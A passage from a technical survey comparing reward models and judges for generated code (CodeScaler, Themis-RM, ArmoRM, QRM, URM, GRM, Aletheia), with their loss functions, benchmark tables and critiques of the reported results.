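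Zhu and colleagues compared their strict pass/fail rule with a looser one, closer to AceCodeRM's, that counts a program as good if it passes more than 70% of the tests. After reinforcement learning, the average score on four benchmarks was 38.6% with the strict rule and 37.9% with the looser one. They conclude that strict labels are better, but the whole difference comes from MBPP, where the strict rule scored 4.8 points higher. The looser rule scored 1.1 points higher on CodeContests and 1.8 points higher on CodeForces, the two harder contest sets.

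#### Turning scores into rewards

A program that doesn't parse fails its tests automatically, but a reward model may still give it a high score. This is why programs that fail CodeScaler's syntax check get zero reward, as do answers that split the code into several blocks. For valid code with raw score *r*, the reward is

ln(1 + exp(*r*)),

which is always positive, so valid code always beats invalid code. The formula hardly changes high scores but compresses negative ones. Correct programs had an average raw score of 10.94, which stays at 10.94, and incorrect ones averaged 3.77, which becomes 3.79. A raw score of −3 becomes 0.05. The constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free therefore does matter here. If the judge happened to score all answers to one task below −5, valid and invalid code would get almost the same reward.

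The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of programs for each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because a reward model can rank programs that all fail the tests, it may help the code-writing model improve on hard tasks. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in reward, so when all the programs are equally bad, the code-writing model may learn from noise.

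#### Reinforcement-learning results

The table compares training with test rewards to training with CodeScaler's scores on three datasets, two of them synthetic. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that solved the task, averaged across LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% and the 14-billion-parameter model 31.8%.

| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler |
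|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder (contest problems) | 37.0 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| KodCode (synthetic) | 33.5 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| rStarCoder (synthetic) | 35.4 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

CodeScaler has the higher average in all six comparisons, though by less than a point in one. Part of its 9.2-point lead over the Skywork model on the contest problems comes from the code checks and the reward formula, which the Skywork run lacked. With both added, Skywork averages 32.0% on the four benchmarks, leaving a 6.6-point gap attributable to the new preference training.

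Since CodeScaler needs no tests once trained, Zhu and colleagues also added 20,000 generated problems without tests. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.6%, 14.6 points above the untrained model. The original 24,000 problems accounted for most of this gain, and the extra ones added only 1.0 point. On the larger set, training with Skywork as the judge collapsed as the answers grew longer and longer, and performance with AceCodeRM declined steadily.

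#### Selection and speed

Zhu and colleagues compared the judges with CURE on best-of-8 selection. CURE generates eight tests per problem and keeps the program that passes the most. On LiveCodeBench, CURE solved 43.6% of problems, CodeScaler 41.3% and Skywork 37.7%. Across all four benchmarks, CodeScaler averaged 42.9%, Skywork 41.2% and AceCodeRM 40.5%. The paper also prints 44.2% for CodeScaler, but its four scores average to 42.9%. The two smaller versions of CodeScaler, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, beat Skywork as training rewards but not at best-of-8 selection.

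The reported tenfold speed advantage over tests was measured on 467 CodeForces problems using one GPU. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to score eight candidates. CURE took 3.20 seconds, with 2.10 spent writing the tests and 1.11 running them. If good tests already exist, the advantage shrinks to about 3.5 times. These times exclude generating the candidates, which both methods require. If that took 10 seconds, for example, the whole process would take 10.3 seconds with CodeScaler and 13.2 with CURE.

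### Themis-RM

Themis-RM is a family of six models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen3. Paul and colleagues trained them in two stages. The first stage used about 110,000 general preference pairs, mostly about helpful and harmless answers, and the second used about 354,000 code pairs. The code pairs come from commits, contest solutions and model-written answers into which the team inserted bugs.

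The criteria prompt determines which of the five qualities Themis-RM's single number measures, so scoring a program on each of the five separately takes five passes. In training, 65% of the examples had a prompt naming one criterion, 20% had one listing all five, and 15% had none. The five scores shouldn't be compared, because the criteria prompt is part of the input and the free constant may change with it. For example, a program that scores 4 for security and 2 for readability is not necessarily more secure than it is readable.

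#### The extra loss terms

Paul and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the better and worse programs and *p*(*y*₁) is the probability that the model would write the better program, the paper prints the loss for one pair as

−[ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + λ ln *p*(*y*₁) + μ(*r*₁ + *r*₂)²].

The λ term is an ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to keep predicting the text of good programs while it learns to score. This discourages the last vector from encoding features that separate the training pairs but are of little use elsewhere. The weight λ was 0.4 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second.

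The μ term is the centring term from Eisenstein and colleagues, but it is printed with the wrong sign. Because of the minus sign in front of the brackets, a larger sum of scores gives a lower loss. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and the second-stage weight of 0.001, adding 100 to both scores would lower the loss by about 40.6 without changing their order, and adding more would lower it without limit.

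The software points to the opposite sign. Paul and colleagues trained with a modified version of TRL, a library whose documentation, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, describes a term that "minimizes the squared sum of the rewards". The source code of EasyDeL, another training library, likewise adds the squared sum to a loss that training minimises. The Themis project's own web page calls the term a "magnitude penalty". The slip may come from Eisenstein and colleagues, who print the term with the same wrong sign although their text describes pulling the scores towards zero. The loss was therefore almost certainly

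−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) − λ ln *p*(*y*₁) + μ(*r*₁ + *r*₂)².

The name "magnitude penalty" is slightly misleading, because scores of 50 and −50 add up to zero and incur no penalty. For a single pair, the term pulls the midpoint of the two scores toward zero but doesn't limit the gap between them. With three programs it is more restrictive, because all three pairs of scores add up to zero only if every score is zero. This may be why larger weights of 0.1 and 0.5 compressed the scores and reduced accuracy, especially when Paul and colleagues had the model rank longer lists.

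#### What each part contributes

Accuracy on Themis-CodeRewardBench rises with model size, from 79.3% for the smallest model to 89.8% at 8 billion parameters and 91.8% at 32 billion. Paul and colleagues retrained or altered the 8-billion-parameter version to measure the effect of each part.

| Version of Themis-RM-8B | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 89.78 |
| Without the two extra loss terms | 87.23 |
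| Without the extra terms or the first training stage | 85.14 |
| Trained without criteria prompts | 87.88 |
| Full model, but with the all-criteria prompt for every test pair | 88.16 |
| Trained on correctness pairs only | 78.61 |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 77.07 |

The extra loss terms together add about 2.6 points, but this comparison cannot show which ones help. Criteria prompts add 1.9 points, mostly because the prompt names the right criterion for each test pair. When the prompt lists all five criteria, the full model is only 0.3 points better than one trained without prompts. A developer who doesn't know which quality matters for a given program can expect little benefit from criteria prompts.

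The team trained a separate judge for each criterion and combined their weights to build the merged model. The next table compares percentage preference accuracy on each criterion.

| Criterion | Model trained on this criterion | Merged model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 90.3 | 83.6 | 91.8 |
| Execution efficiency | 82.7 | 70.0 | 83.7 |
| Memory efficiency | 83.7 | 73.2 | 92.0 |
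| Readability and maintainability | 71.1 | 62.4 | 86.1 |
| Security | 87.3 | 78.4 | 93.3 |

The merged model does worse on each criterion than the specialist for that criterion, and worse overall than the correctness specialist. Paul and colleagues think this is probably because the scale of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, so the specialists can end up with very different score ranges, and the μ term is too weak to align them. The full model beats every specialist, which they take as a sign that training on one criterion helps with the others. However, the full model also trained on more pairs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

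### Weaknesses

A scalar reward model gives no reasons for its score. If it ranks one program above another, the cause could be a variable's starting value or an irrelevant difference in layout, and the score doesn't show which. A developer can change one detail at a time and see how the score changes, but has to guess which details to try.

The arbitrary scale makes it hard to decide when a program is good enough. Zhu and colleagues call CodeScaler's scores well calibrated because a correct program outscored an incorrect one in 87.9% of random pairs and the top-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. These figures show that the scores separate good programs from bad ones, but not that a score of 7 means the same chance of being correct on an easy task as on a hard one. They also probably overstate CodeScaler's performance, since the programs were generated while Qwen3-8B-Base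 was training on the contest problems, as were CodeScaler's preference pairs.

Scalar reward models also depend heavily on their training data. CodeScaler's extra training made it a much better reward for contest problems than the Skywork model it started from, but not a better judge of code in general. On Themis-CodeRewardBench, the training raised accuracy on correctness by only 0.2 points and lowered it by 3.4 points on execution efficiency, about 1.6 on readability and about 1.7 on security. Themis-RM-8B leads both models by about 10 points on this test set, though some of the test set's sources resemble Themis-RM-8B's training data. On RewardBench 2, a general-purpose test set, Themis-RM-8B scores 65.9%, compared with 76.5% for CodeScaler and 76.9% for Skywork.

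The choice of programming languages in the training data also affects accuracy. Paul and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs each. The version trained on all eight languages was 85.3% accurate, and the version trained only on Python was 78.6% accurate. The Python-only model scored 86.0% on Python and 83.4% on JavaScript but only 69.5% on C#.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly varied, but when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. The tasks were chat and summarisation, where several answers can be equally good. The disagreement may be smaller for code with a clear right answer, but two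 models with similar preference accuracy may still select different programs.

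## Reward models with custom heads

Developers often derive preference pairs from ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 is then treated the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. A custom head can learn from the ratings themselves. It may predict a separate rating for each quality of an answer, or a spread of plausible ratings instead of a scalar model's single best guess.

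Sorting and best-of-N selection require one number per candidate, so these models also need a rule for combining their outputs. The five models below were all built mainly for chat. Four have 8-billion-parameter versions built on Llama 3 or 3.1, and the fifth, LDL-Reward, has 27 billion parameters.

### ArmoRM: one output per attribute

Wang and colleagues started from FsfairX, a scalar reward model built on Llama 3. They froze its weights and replaced the output layer with one that predicts 19 attributes. If *h* is the last token's vector and *w*ᵢ holds the trained weights for attribute *i*, the predicted rating is

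*r*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*h*.

Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, all rescaled to 0–1. The ratings come from eight datasets, each covering only some of the attributes, so the loss omits missing ratings. The base model is frozen, so this step needs only ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

The five code attributes are complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability. None measures whether a program works, although a general correctness attribute applies to answers of any kind.

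Most of the attributes favour long answers. ArmoRM corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity *v*:

*r*ᵢ′ = *r*ᵢ − λᵢ*v*.

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted attribute had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

A small *gating network* then decides how much each attribute counts. It reads the vector at the end of the task description, before the answer begins, and returns 19 weights *g*ᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

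*R* = *g*₁*r*₁′ + *g*₂*r*₂′ + … + *g*₁₉*r*₁₉′.

The gating network learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss while everything else stays frozen.

Suppose one answer contains only the code for candidate A, and another contains the faulty candidate B with a clear explanation. To simplify the arithmetic, only two attributes have weight, and their ratings already include the verbosity correction.

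| Answer | Correctness | Explanation | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bare code | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B, with explanation | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

A scores higher with the first set of weights, and B with the second. A scores higher only when the correctness weight is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The gating network might produce the first set for "write a function" and the second for "show a beginner how to write a function". Rewording the task could therefore reverse the choice between the same two programs.

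For a given task, ArmoRM's final score is a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, as in a scalar reward model. This is because the weights *g*ᵢ are the same for every candidate, and each adjusted attribute is itself a weighted sum of those entries. Unlike a scalar model, ArmoRM can change the weights from task to task, and it lets a developer see which attributes produced the score.

### QRM, URM and LDL-Reward: a spread of ratings

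When raters disagree, a model trained on squared error learns to predict their average. A program that half the raters would score 0.2 and half 1.0 then gets the same predicted score as one that everybody would score 0.6. Distributional heads are designed to preserve this difference.

#### QRM

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) keeps ArmoRM's 19 attributes and frozen base. Its model, QRM, predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings should fall below.

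When training for quantile τ, the loss is τ(*y* − *q*) if the prediction *q* is below the actual rating *y*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if it is above. For the 90% quantile, guessing too low gives nine times the loss of guessing too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until about 90% of ratings lie below it.

A gating network combines the attributes one quantile at a time:

*Q*(τ) = *g*₁*Q*₁(τ) + *g*₂*Q*₂(τ) + … + *g*₁₉*Q*₁₉(τ).

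The final score is the expected value of the result, which one can estimate by averaging the 19 combined quantiles.

Averaging quantiles doesn't quite produce a mixture that can have several peaks, which is how Dorka describes the combined result. If two equally weighted attributes are certain to be 0 and 1, a true mixture has half its probability at 0 and half at 1. The averaged quantiles all equal 0.5, so they no longer show the conflict between the attributes. The expected value is 0.5 either way, so the ranking of candidates doesn't suffer.

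The expected value ignores the spread of the predicted ratings. Dorka replaced it with the average of −exp(−λ*r*), which penalises low ratings heavily. With λ = 2, a program certain to get 0.6 scores −0.30, while one equally likely to get 0.2 or 1.0 scores −0.40. In reinforcement learning on chat data, this reward raised the low end of the predicted ratings without lowering the average. However, QRM supplied both the reward and the measurements, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed fewer bad answers.

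#### URM

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (URM; Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) models the ratings for each attribute as a normal distribution, and its head predicts the mean μᵢ and standard deviation *s*ᵢ. Unlike ArmoRM and QRM, URM trains the base model along with the head, using HelpSteer2, a set of rated chat answers. Its score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. The weights are fixed in the Llama 3 version and set by a gating network in the Llama 3.1 version. The sum of the variances *s*ᵢ² measures its uncertainty.

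Lou and colleagues tried two ways of training the head. One is maximum likelihood, which makes the actual ratings as probable as possible under the predicted curve. The curve widens for answers whose ratings are hard to predict. The other draws a random score from the curve and minimises its squared distance from the actual rating *R*ᵢ. Averaged over the random draws, that loss equals

(μᵢ − *R*ᵢ)² + *s*ᵢ².

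The second term is smallest when *s*ᵢ is zero, however much the ratings vary. The random draws therefore act as noise that may make training more robust, but the resulting spread is a poor measure of uncertainty. This fits the results, in which the random-draw version ranked answers better on RewardBench and the maximum-likelihood version gave better uncertainty estimates. Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version whenever they needed those estimates.

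The uncertainty estimates did help in chat training. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes the usual method, which uses the variance as a penalty on the reward. The model that Lou and colleagues trained without a penalty beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons, and penalising answers above an uncertainty threshold raised that figure.

A small variance means that similar answers got similar ratings in training, so it is only limited evidence that code is correct. If URM fails to account for the starting value in candidate B, it can still give B a high mean and a small variance. Lou and colleagues also built an ensemble of three URMs with different random seeds and treated disagreement between them as a warning. This can catch some mistakes, but models with the same base and training data may all miss the same bug.

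#### LDL-Reward

LDL is short for label distribution learning, a general technique in which a model assigns a probability to every possible label. QRM fixes the probabilities and predicts the ratings that go with them, whereas label distribution learning fixes the ratings and predicts their probabilities. If *p*ₖ is the probability of rating *k*, the usual way to get a single score is the expected rating,

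*s* = Σ *k* *p*ₖ.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the score is the weighted average of the ratings, 4.6. The distribution can have any shape, including one with two peaks, which URM's bell curve cannot represent.

### GRM: keeping the text layer

When a new scoring layer replaces the text layer, it starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the base model had already learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the text layer next to the new scoring layer. Both read the same internal vectors, and the loss combines their two tasks:

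*L* = (1 − α)*L*(preference) + α*L*(text).

The preference part is the Bradley–Terry loss. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of the text part, and the simplest was also the most stable:

*L*(text) = −ln σ(β ln *p*(*y*₁)),

where *p*(*y*₁) is the probability that the model would write the better answer, and β sets the strength of the effect. The final score is just the number from the scoring layer. GRM is thus a scalar reward model when it judges a program, and its extra layer matters only during training. The λ term in Themis-RM's loss comes from the same idea.

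The method helped most on unfamiliar data. With a 2-billion-parameter base model and 400,000 training pairs, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The gains were larger with 40,000 training pairs, where accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.5% on the held-out pairs and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment.

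### Scores on code

Neither GRM nor the other custom-head models stand out on Themis-CodeRewardBench, although GRM's results suggest that it should do well on code, which is unlike the data most chat reward models are trained on. The table shows the preference accuracy, in per cent, that Paul and colleagues measured for 8-billion-parameter models. The last four rows are ordinary scalar models on similar base models.

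| Model | All pairs | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 71.8 | 79.6 | 62.0 | 58.1 | 64.7 | 61.6 |
| QRM (v2) | 71.8 | 80.2 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 62.4 |
| URM | 71.6 | 79.9 | 60.7 | 65.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| GRM | 71.8 | 79.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| OffsetBias | 71.8 | 79.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 65.3 |
| FsfairX | 73.5 | 81.0 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
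| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 75.8 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| Athene-8B | 76.6 | 82.1 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

The four custom-head models score within 0.2 points of each other overall. The margin of error on each score would be about 0.9 points even if all 8,866 pairs were independent, so the order of the four is not meaningful. The scalar models differ by almost 5 points even though they all have the same kind of head, so something else must account for that spread. The most obvious candidate is the training data.

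FsfairX is a closer comparison because ArmoRM's frozen base comes from it. On RewardBench's four main categories, FsfairX averages 84.7%, ArmoRM 90.8% and the original QRM 91.2%. (Dorka reports 83.6% for FsfairX, but that average includes a fifth category left out of the other two.) On code, ArmoRM scores 1.8 points lower than FsfairX. It loses 2.6 points on readability, even though it has attributes for readability, and gains only on execution efficiency. ArmoRM's new layers learned which parts of *h* predict ratings and preferences in mostly general data, and what they learned didn't carry over to pairs of programs.

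GRM gives a similar result. Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version from the same base model and on the same data as FsfairX. It scored higher than FsfairX on RewardBench, at 87.0%, but 1.7 points lower on code.

Lou and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the head from that of the training data, though they tested on RewardBench and not on code. They trained URM from two starting models and included a version that predicts a single number for each attribute instead of a distribution.

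| Version | Started from FsfairX | Started from Skywork-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| One number per attribute | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| Spread, trained with random draws | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Spread, trained by maximum likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |

Skywork-Reward had already been trained on HelpSteer2, and FsfairX had not. Predicting plain attributes raised FsfairX's score by 3.9 points and lowered Skywork-Reward's by 0.5. The new data had a larger effect than adding a spread, which changed the results by between −0.7 and 1.6 points.

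Training data probably matter more than the head for judging code, but these comparisons don't prove it. The scalar models in the table differ in more than their data, and the version of QRM that Paul and colleagues tested is a later one built on Llama 3.1. The custom heads also had little code to learn from. ArmoRM learned its code attributes from about 50,000 rated examples, a small part of its training data. A fair test would train a scalar head and a custom head from the same base on the same code data, and none of these comparisons does that. Preference accuracy also doesn't take into account the spread that QRM and URM predict, so it can't show whether the spread would help a developer decide which programs to test.

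LDL-Reward scores 75.6% overall and 84.3% on correctness, but it is more than three times as large as the others. The two other reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base score close to chance, so there is no sound baseline for judging its custom head.

### A head per criterion or a criterion in the prompt

ArmoRM and Themis-RM judge a program on several qualities in different ways. ArmoRM returns all its attributes in one pass, and a developer can then try new weights without running the language model again. In an experiment that depends on this, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of ArmoRM's attributes to create training preferences, then tests the trained models on five attributes, three of which were not used in training.

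Themis-RM needs a separate pass for each criterion, but because the criterion is in the prompt, it can influence how the model processes every line of the program. ArmoRM instead has to fit the information for all its attributes into one vector. Training Themis-RM on a criterion also requires only preference pairs, which commits can supply, whereas ArmoRM's attribute layer requires ratings, which limits what it can assess. ArmoRM has no attribute for a program's speed, memory use or security, and changing the weights on its existing attributes can't make up for that.

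Attribute ratings have the advantage of a shared range from 0 to 1, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, but they still aren't fully comparable. Human annotators rated some of ArmoRM's datasets and GPT-4 rated others, under different instructions, so Wang and colleagues kept even similar attributes separate.

Paul and colleagues argue that criteria prompts remove the need for criterion-specific modules. Naming the right criterion did help Themis-RM-8B, but they did not train a version with one head per criterion. Their closest comparison was the merged model, which probably suffered from mismatched score scales. A model that learns all its heads together might not have that problem.

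### Loading the model and reading its score

Standard software for scalar reward models is designed for a base model with one added layer. It doesn't support ArmoRM's verbosity correction or gating network, so a developer needs code written for that model. This often means running Python files downloaded with the weights. These files need a security check and can break when the surrounding library changes. GRM avoids most of these problems because its text layer isn't used for scoring.

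A program written for a single score may read the wrong output from these models without raising an error. It might take the first of ArmoRM's 19 attributes as the final score, or treat one of URM's standard deviations as a rating. A quick check is to score a few pairs with obvious answers and compare the results with the developer's example.

Even the correct score can cause errors in software designed for another model. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the inner workings of reward models, reports typical gaps between better and worse answers of 4 to 10 points for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. The small gaps probably result from ArmoRM's training, in which the Bradley–Terry loss multiplied each gap by a factor that started at 100. They don't affect best-of-N selection if the software keeps enough decimal places, but a program that rounds to one decimal place would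 turn scores of 0.14 and 0.11 into a tie. In reinforcement learning, a length penalty tuned for Skywork's scores could easily exceed the entire gap between ArmoRM's scores for a better and a worse program.

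## Generative judges that reason before they score

A generative judge can write out what the code does before it gives a verdict, whereas a scalar or custom-head judge has to detect a bug in a single pass over the program. Each token the generative judge writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones. For example, it can trace candidate B line by line on the list −3, −1, −2 and find that the running total stays at zero.

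### From prompt to verdict

The prompt that Venkatkrishna and colleagues wrote for Aletheia is typical. It describes the model as an expert judge of coding problems, gives the task and the lettered candidates, and states that exactly one candidate is completely correct. The judge must give its answer as a letter in a LaTeX box. For the two example programs, the correct answer is A.

A parser looks for the box and ignores the rest. If the judge runs out of tokens before writing the box, there is no verdict, and Aletheia counts the answer as wrong. Verdicts in free text are harder to extract. Farrag compared a strict parser, which accepts YES or NO only on a line of its own or after "Answer:", with one that takes the first YES or NO anywhere in the response. Their results differed on only 28 of 30,597 answers, so parsing is a minor problem with current models. Small trained judges can fail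 much more often; one Aletheia judge with 1.5 billion parameters gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time.

### Generative Verifiers and later training methods

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to give their verdict as an ordinary next token. The simplest version reads a task and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" It learns to continue with Yes after correct solutions and No after wrong ones, and its score is the probability of Yes. A second version first writes a step-by-step check *v*, so the score becomes

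*r* = *P*(Yes | task, solution, *v*).

A different check can lead to a different score, so Zhang and colleagues usually sampled 32 checks and averaged the results.

Because verdicts and solutions are both text, the same model can learn to write both. The loss is

*L* = *L*(judgements) + λ*L*(correct solutions),

where λ sets how much the solutions count. Some practice at writing solutions made the judges more accurate on every task, but too much made them worse.

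The second version learns from example checks. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write these and kept the ones that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak because a random verdict is right half the time, so poor checks often pass. The checks improved when Gemini was given a reference solution.

The experiments covered school mathematics and word puzzles. In one example, a solution applied a 20% discount to a single $10 subscription, although the problem had two at $10 each. A scalar judge scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the reasoning judge detected the missing subscription and scored the solution 0.0015. On college mathematics, a single attempt was right 47.6% of the time. Selecting the best of 32 attempts raised this to 53.0% with the scalar judge and 56.1% with the reasoning judge. A version of the reasoning judge without written checks did about as well as the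 scalar judge or slightly better, so most of the advantage came from the reasoning rather than the switch to next-token prediction.

This training is a form of imitation, in which the judge learns to reproduce good examples. Other methods also learn from bad ones. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses stored pairs of judgements on the same programs, one with the right verdict (*y*⁺) and one with the wrong verdict (*y*⁻). It minimises

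−ln σ(β[ln(*p*(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(*p*(*y*⁻)/*p*₀(*y*⁻))]),

where *p* is the probability that the judge writes a given text, *p*₀ is the same probability before training, and β sets the strength of the effect. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a log ratio of probabilities in place of each score.

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgements throughout training, and the algorithm makes those with the right verdict more likely. This requires the right answers but no example analyses. DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and the main Aletheia judges are all trained this way. *ExecuCritic* (2026) extends the approach for code by training a critic alongside the code-writing model, on that model's latest programs, so that the critic can learn to spot the mistakes the model currently makes. The critic writes a critique and a score from 0 to 1.

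### Prompting a general model or training a judge

Zhang and colleagues found that small trained judges beat the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was only prompted. A year later, when general models had learned to reason at length, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for code in *CodeJudgeBench*. They tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to contest problems, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted reasoning model, averaged 82.1%, and even the small Qwen3-8B reached 65.6%. Three generative judges trained for the job but without long reasoning, two of them with 70 billion parameters, scored between 56.0% and 57.0%.

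Newer models have overtaken all of these judges, but four are still useful to compare because they share a starting point, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Three developers trained it further for different purposes. The table shows each judge's accuracy, in per cent, at picking the correct program, repair or unit test.

| Model | Further training | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
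| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging answers | 65.5 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Writing code | 65.9 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Solving mathematics, then coding problems | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

Training models to solve problems raised their judging accuracy by up to 9 points, while training them to judge slightly lowered their average accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the usual training data for judges, which mostly records general human preferences, contains too little code. RM-R1 gained 1.3 points on whole programs but lost accuracy on repairs and unit tests.

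Better prompts don't seem to make up for missing reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with reasoning mode on and off. The judges did much worse with reasoning off than with it on, even when worked examples, rubrics or repeated sampling were added.

### Aletheia: which parts of the training matter

Venkatkrishna and colleagues wanted to know which parts of reinforcement learning a code judge needs, since the full procedure is expensive. They took 4,903 contest problems with about 25 tests each and had eight language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java. From these they built lists of two to five programs, each list written by a single model and containing exactly one program that passes every test. The lists are spread evenly over the four lengths, so random guessing gives

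(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4 = 32.08%.

The judges trained on 50,000 easy lists, in which the wrong programs pass at most half of the tests. Of the four test sets, the first contains similar lists for new problems, the second contains programs by stronger models, and the third has wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of the tests, like candidate B. The fourth is adversarial and adds misleading text, such as a claim that a wrong program is the official solution or that the correct program contains an error.

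The full recipe uses GRPO, the algorithm that also trained code-writing models with CodeScaler's scores. For each list, the judge writes 16 judgements of up to 16,384 tokens. A judgement earns 1 point for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format. The other recipes each leave something out:

- Short analysis: the judge explains its choice briefly, within 4,096 tokens.
- No negative examples: the judge imitates its own correct judgements and ignores the wrong ones.
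- No on-policy training: the judge learns by DPO from judgements collected beforehand, so it never trains on what it currently writes.
- Partly on-policy: the judge writes a large batch of judgements and learns from it in four steps before writing more.
- Plain imitation: the judge copies correct judgements collected beforehand, which removes both negative examples and on-policy training.

The table gives average accuracy over the four test sets in per cent, with 95% intervals.

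| Recipe | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4 ± 0.6 | 65.1 ± 0.5 | 80.5 ± 0.5 |
| Short analysis | 35.4 ± 0.7 | 50.1 ± 0.8 | 54.3 ± 0.7 |
| No negative examples | 32.3 ± 0.4 | 52.7 ± 0.5 | 67.2 ± 0.5 |
| No on-policy training (DPO) | 21.1 ± 0.3 | 55.9 ± 0.5 | 73.9 ± 0.5 |
| Partly on-policy | 39.0 ± 0.5 | 55.5 ± 0.5 | 75.3 ± 0.5 |
| Plain imitation | 18.7 ± 0.4 | 39.9 ± 0.5 | 58.6 ± 0.5 |

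The intervals are somewhat too narrow, as with related preference pairs, because many lists come from the same problem. The 3,000 hard lists, for example, come from only 137 problems. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained each judge only once, so a gap of a point or two between recipes could disappear in a second run.

#### On-policy training and small judges

Leaving out on-policy training lowers accuracy by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.2 at 7 billion and 6.7 at 14 billion. The smallest DPO judge does worse than guessing because it often keeps writing without reaching a verdict. It gives a readable answer 43% of the time, and about 49% of those answers are right (21.1 / 43.2). The full recipe's answers are almost always readable, and about 45% of them are right. This suggests that the small DPO judge's main problem is failing to finish, but it doesn't show that the DPO judge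 is better, because it may finish only on the easier lists.

On-policy training penalises rambling when it appears, because any rambling response among the judge's 16 judgements loses a point. DPO compares only stored texts, so it can't respond to what the judge currently writes. The larger DPO judges give a readable verdict at least 94% of the time, which probably explains much of why they need on-policy training less.

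#### Reasoning and large judges

Long reasoning helps larger judges more. The full recipe beats the short analysis by 9.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 15.0 at 7 billion and 26.3 at 14 billion. However, the judges also started from different models. The short-analysis judges started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the others from a version of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. To separate the effect of length from that of the starting model, Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained the reasoning models with smaller token limits.

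| Token limit in training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, short analysis | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| 4,096, reasoning | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| 8,192, reasoning | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| 16,384, reasoning | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

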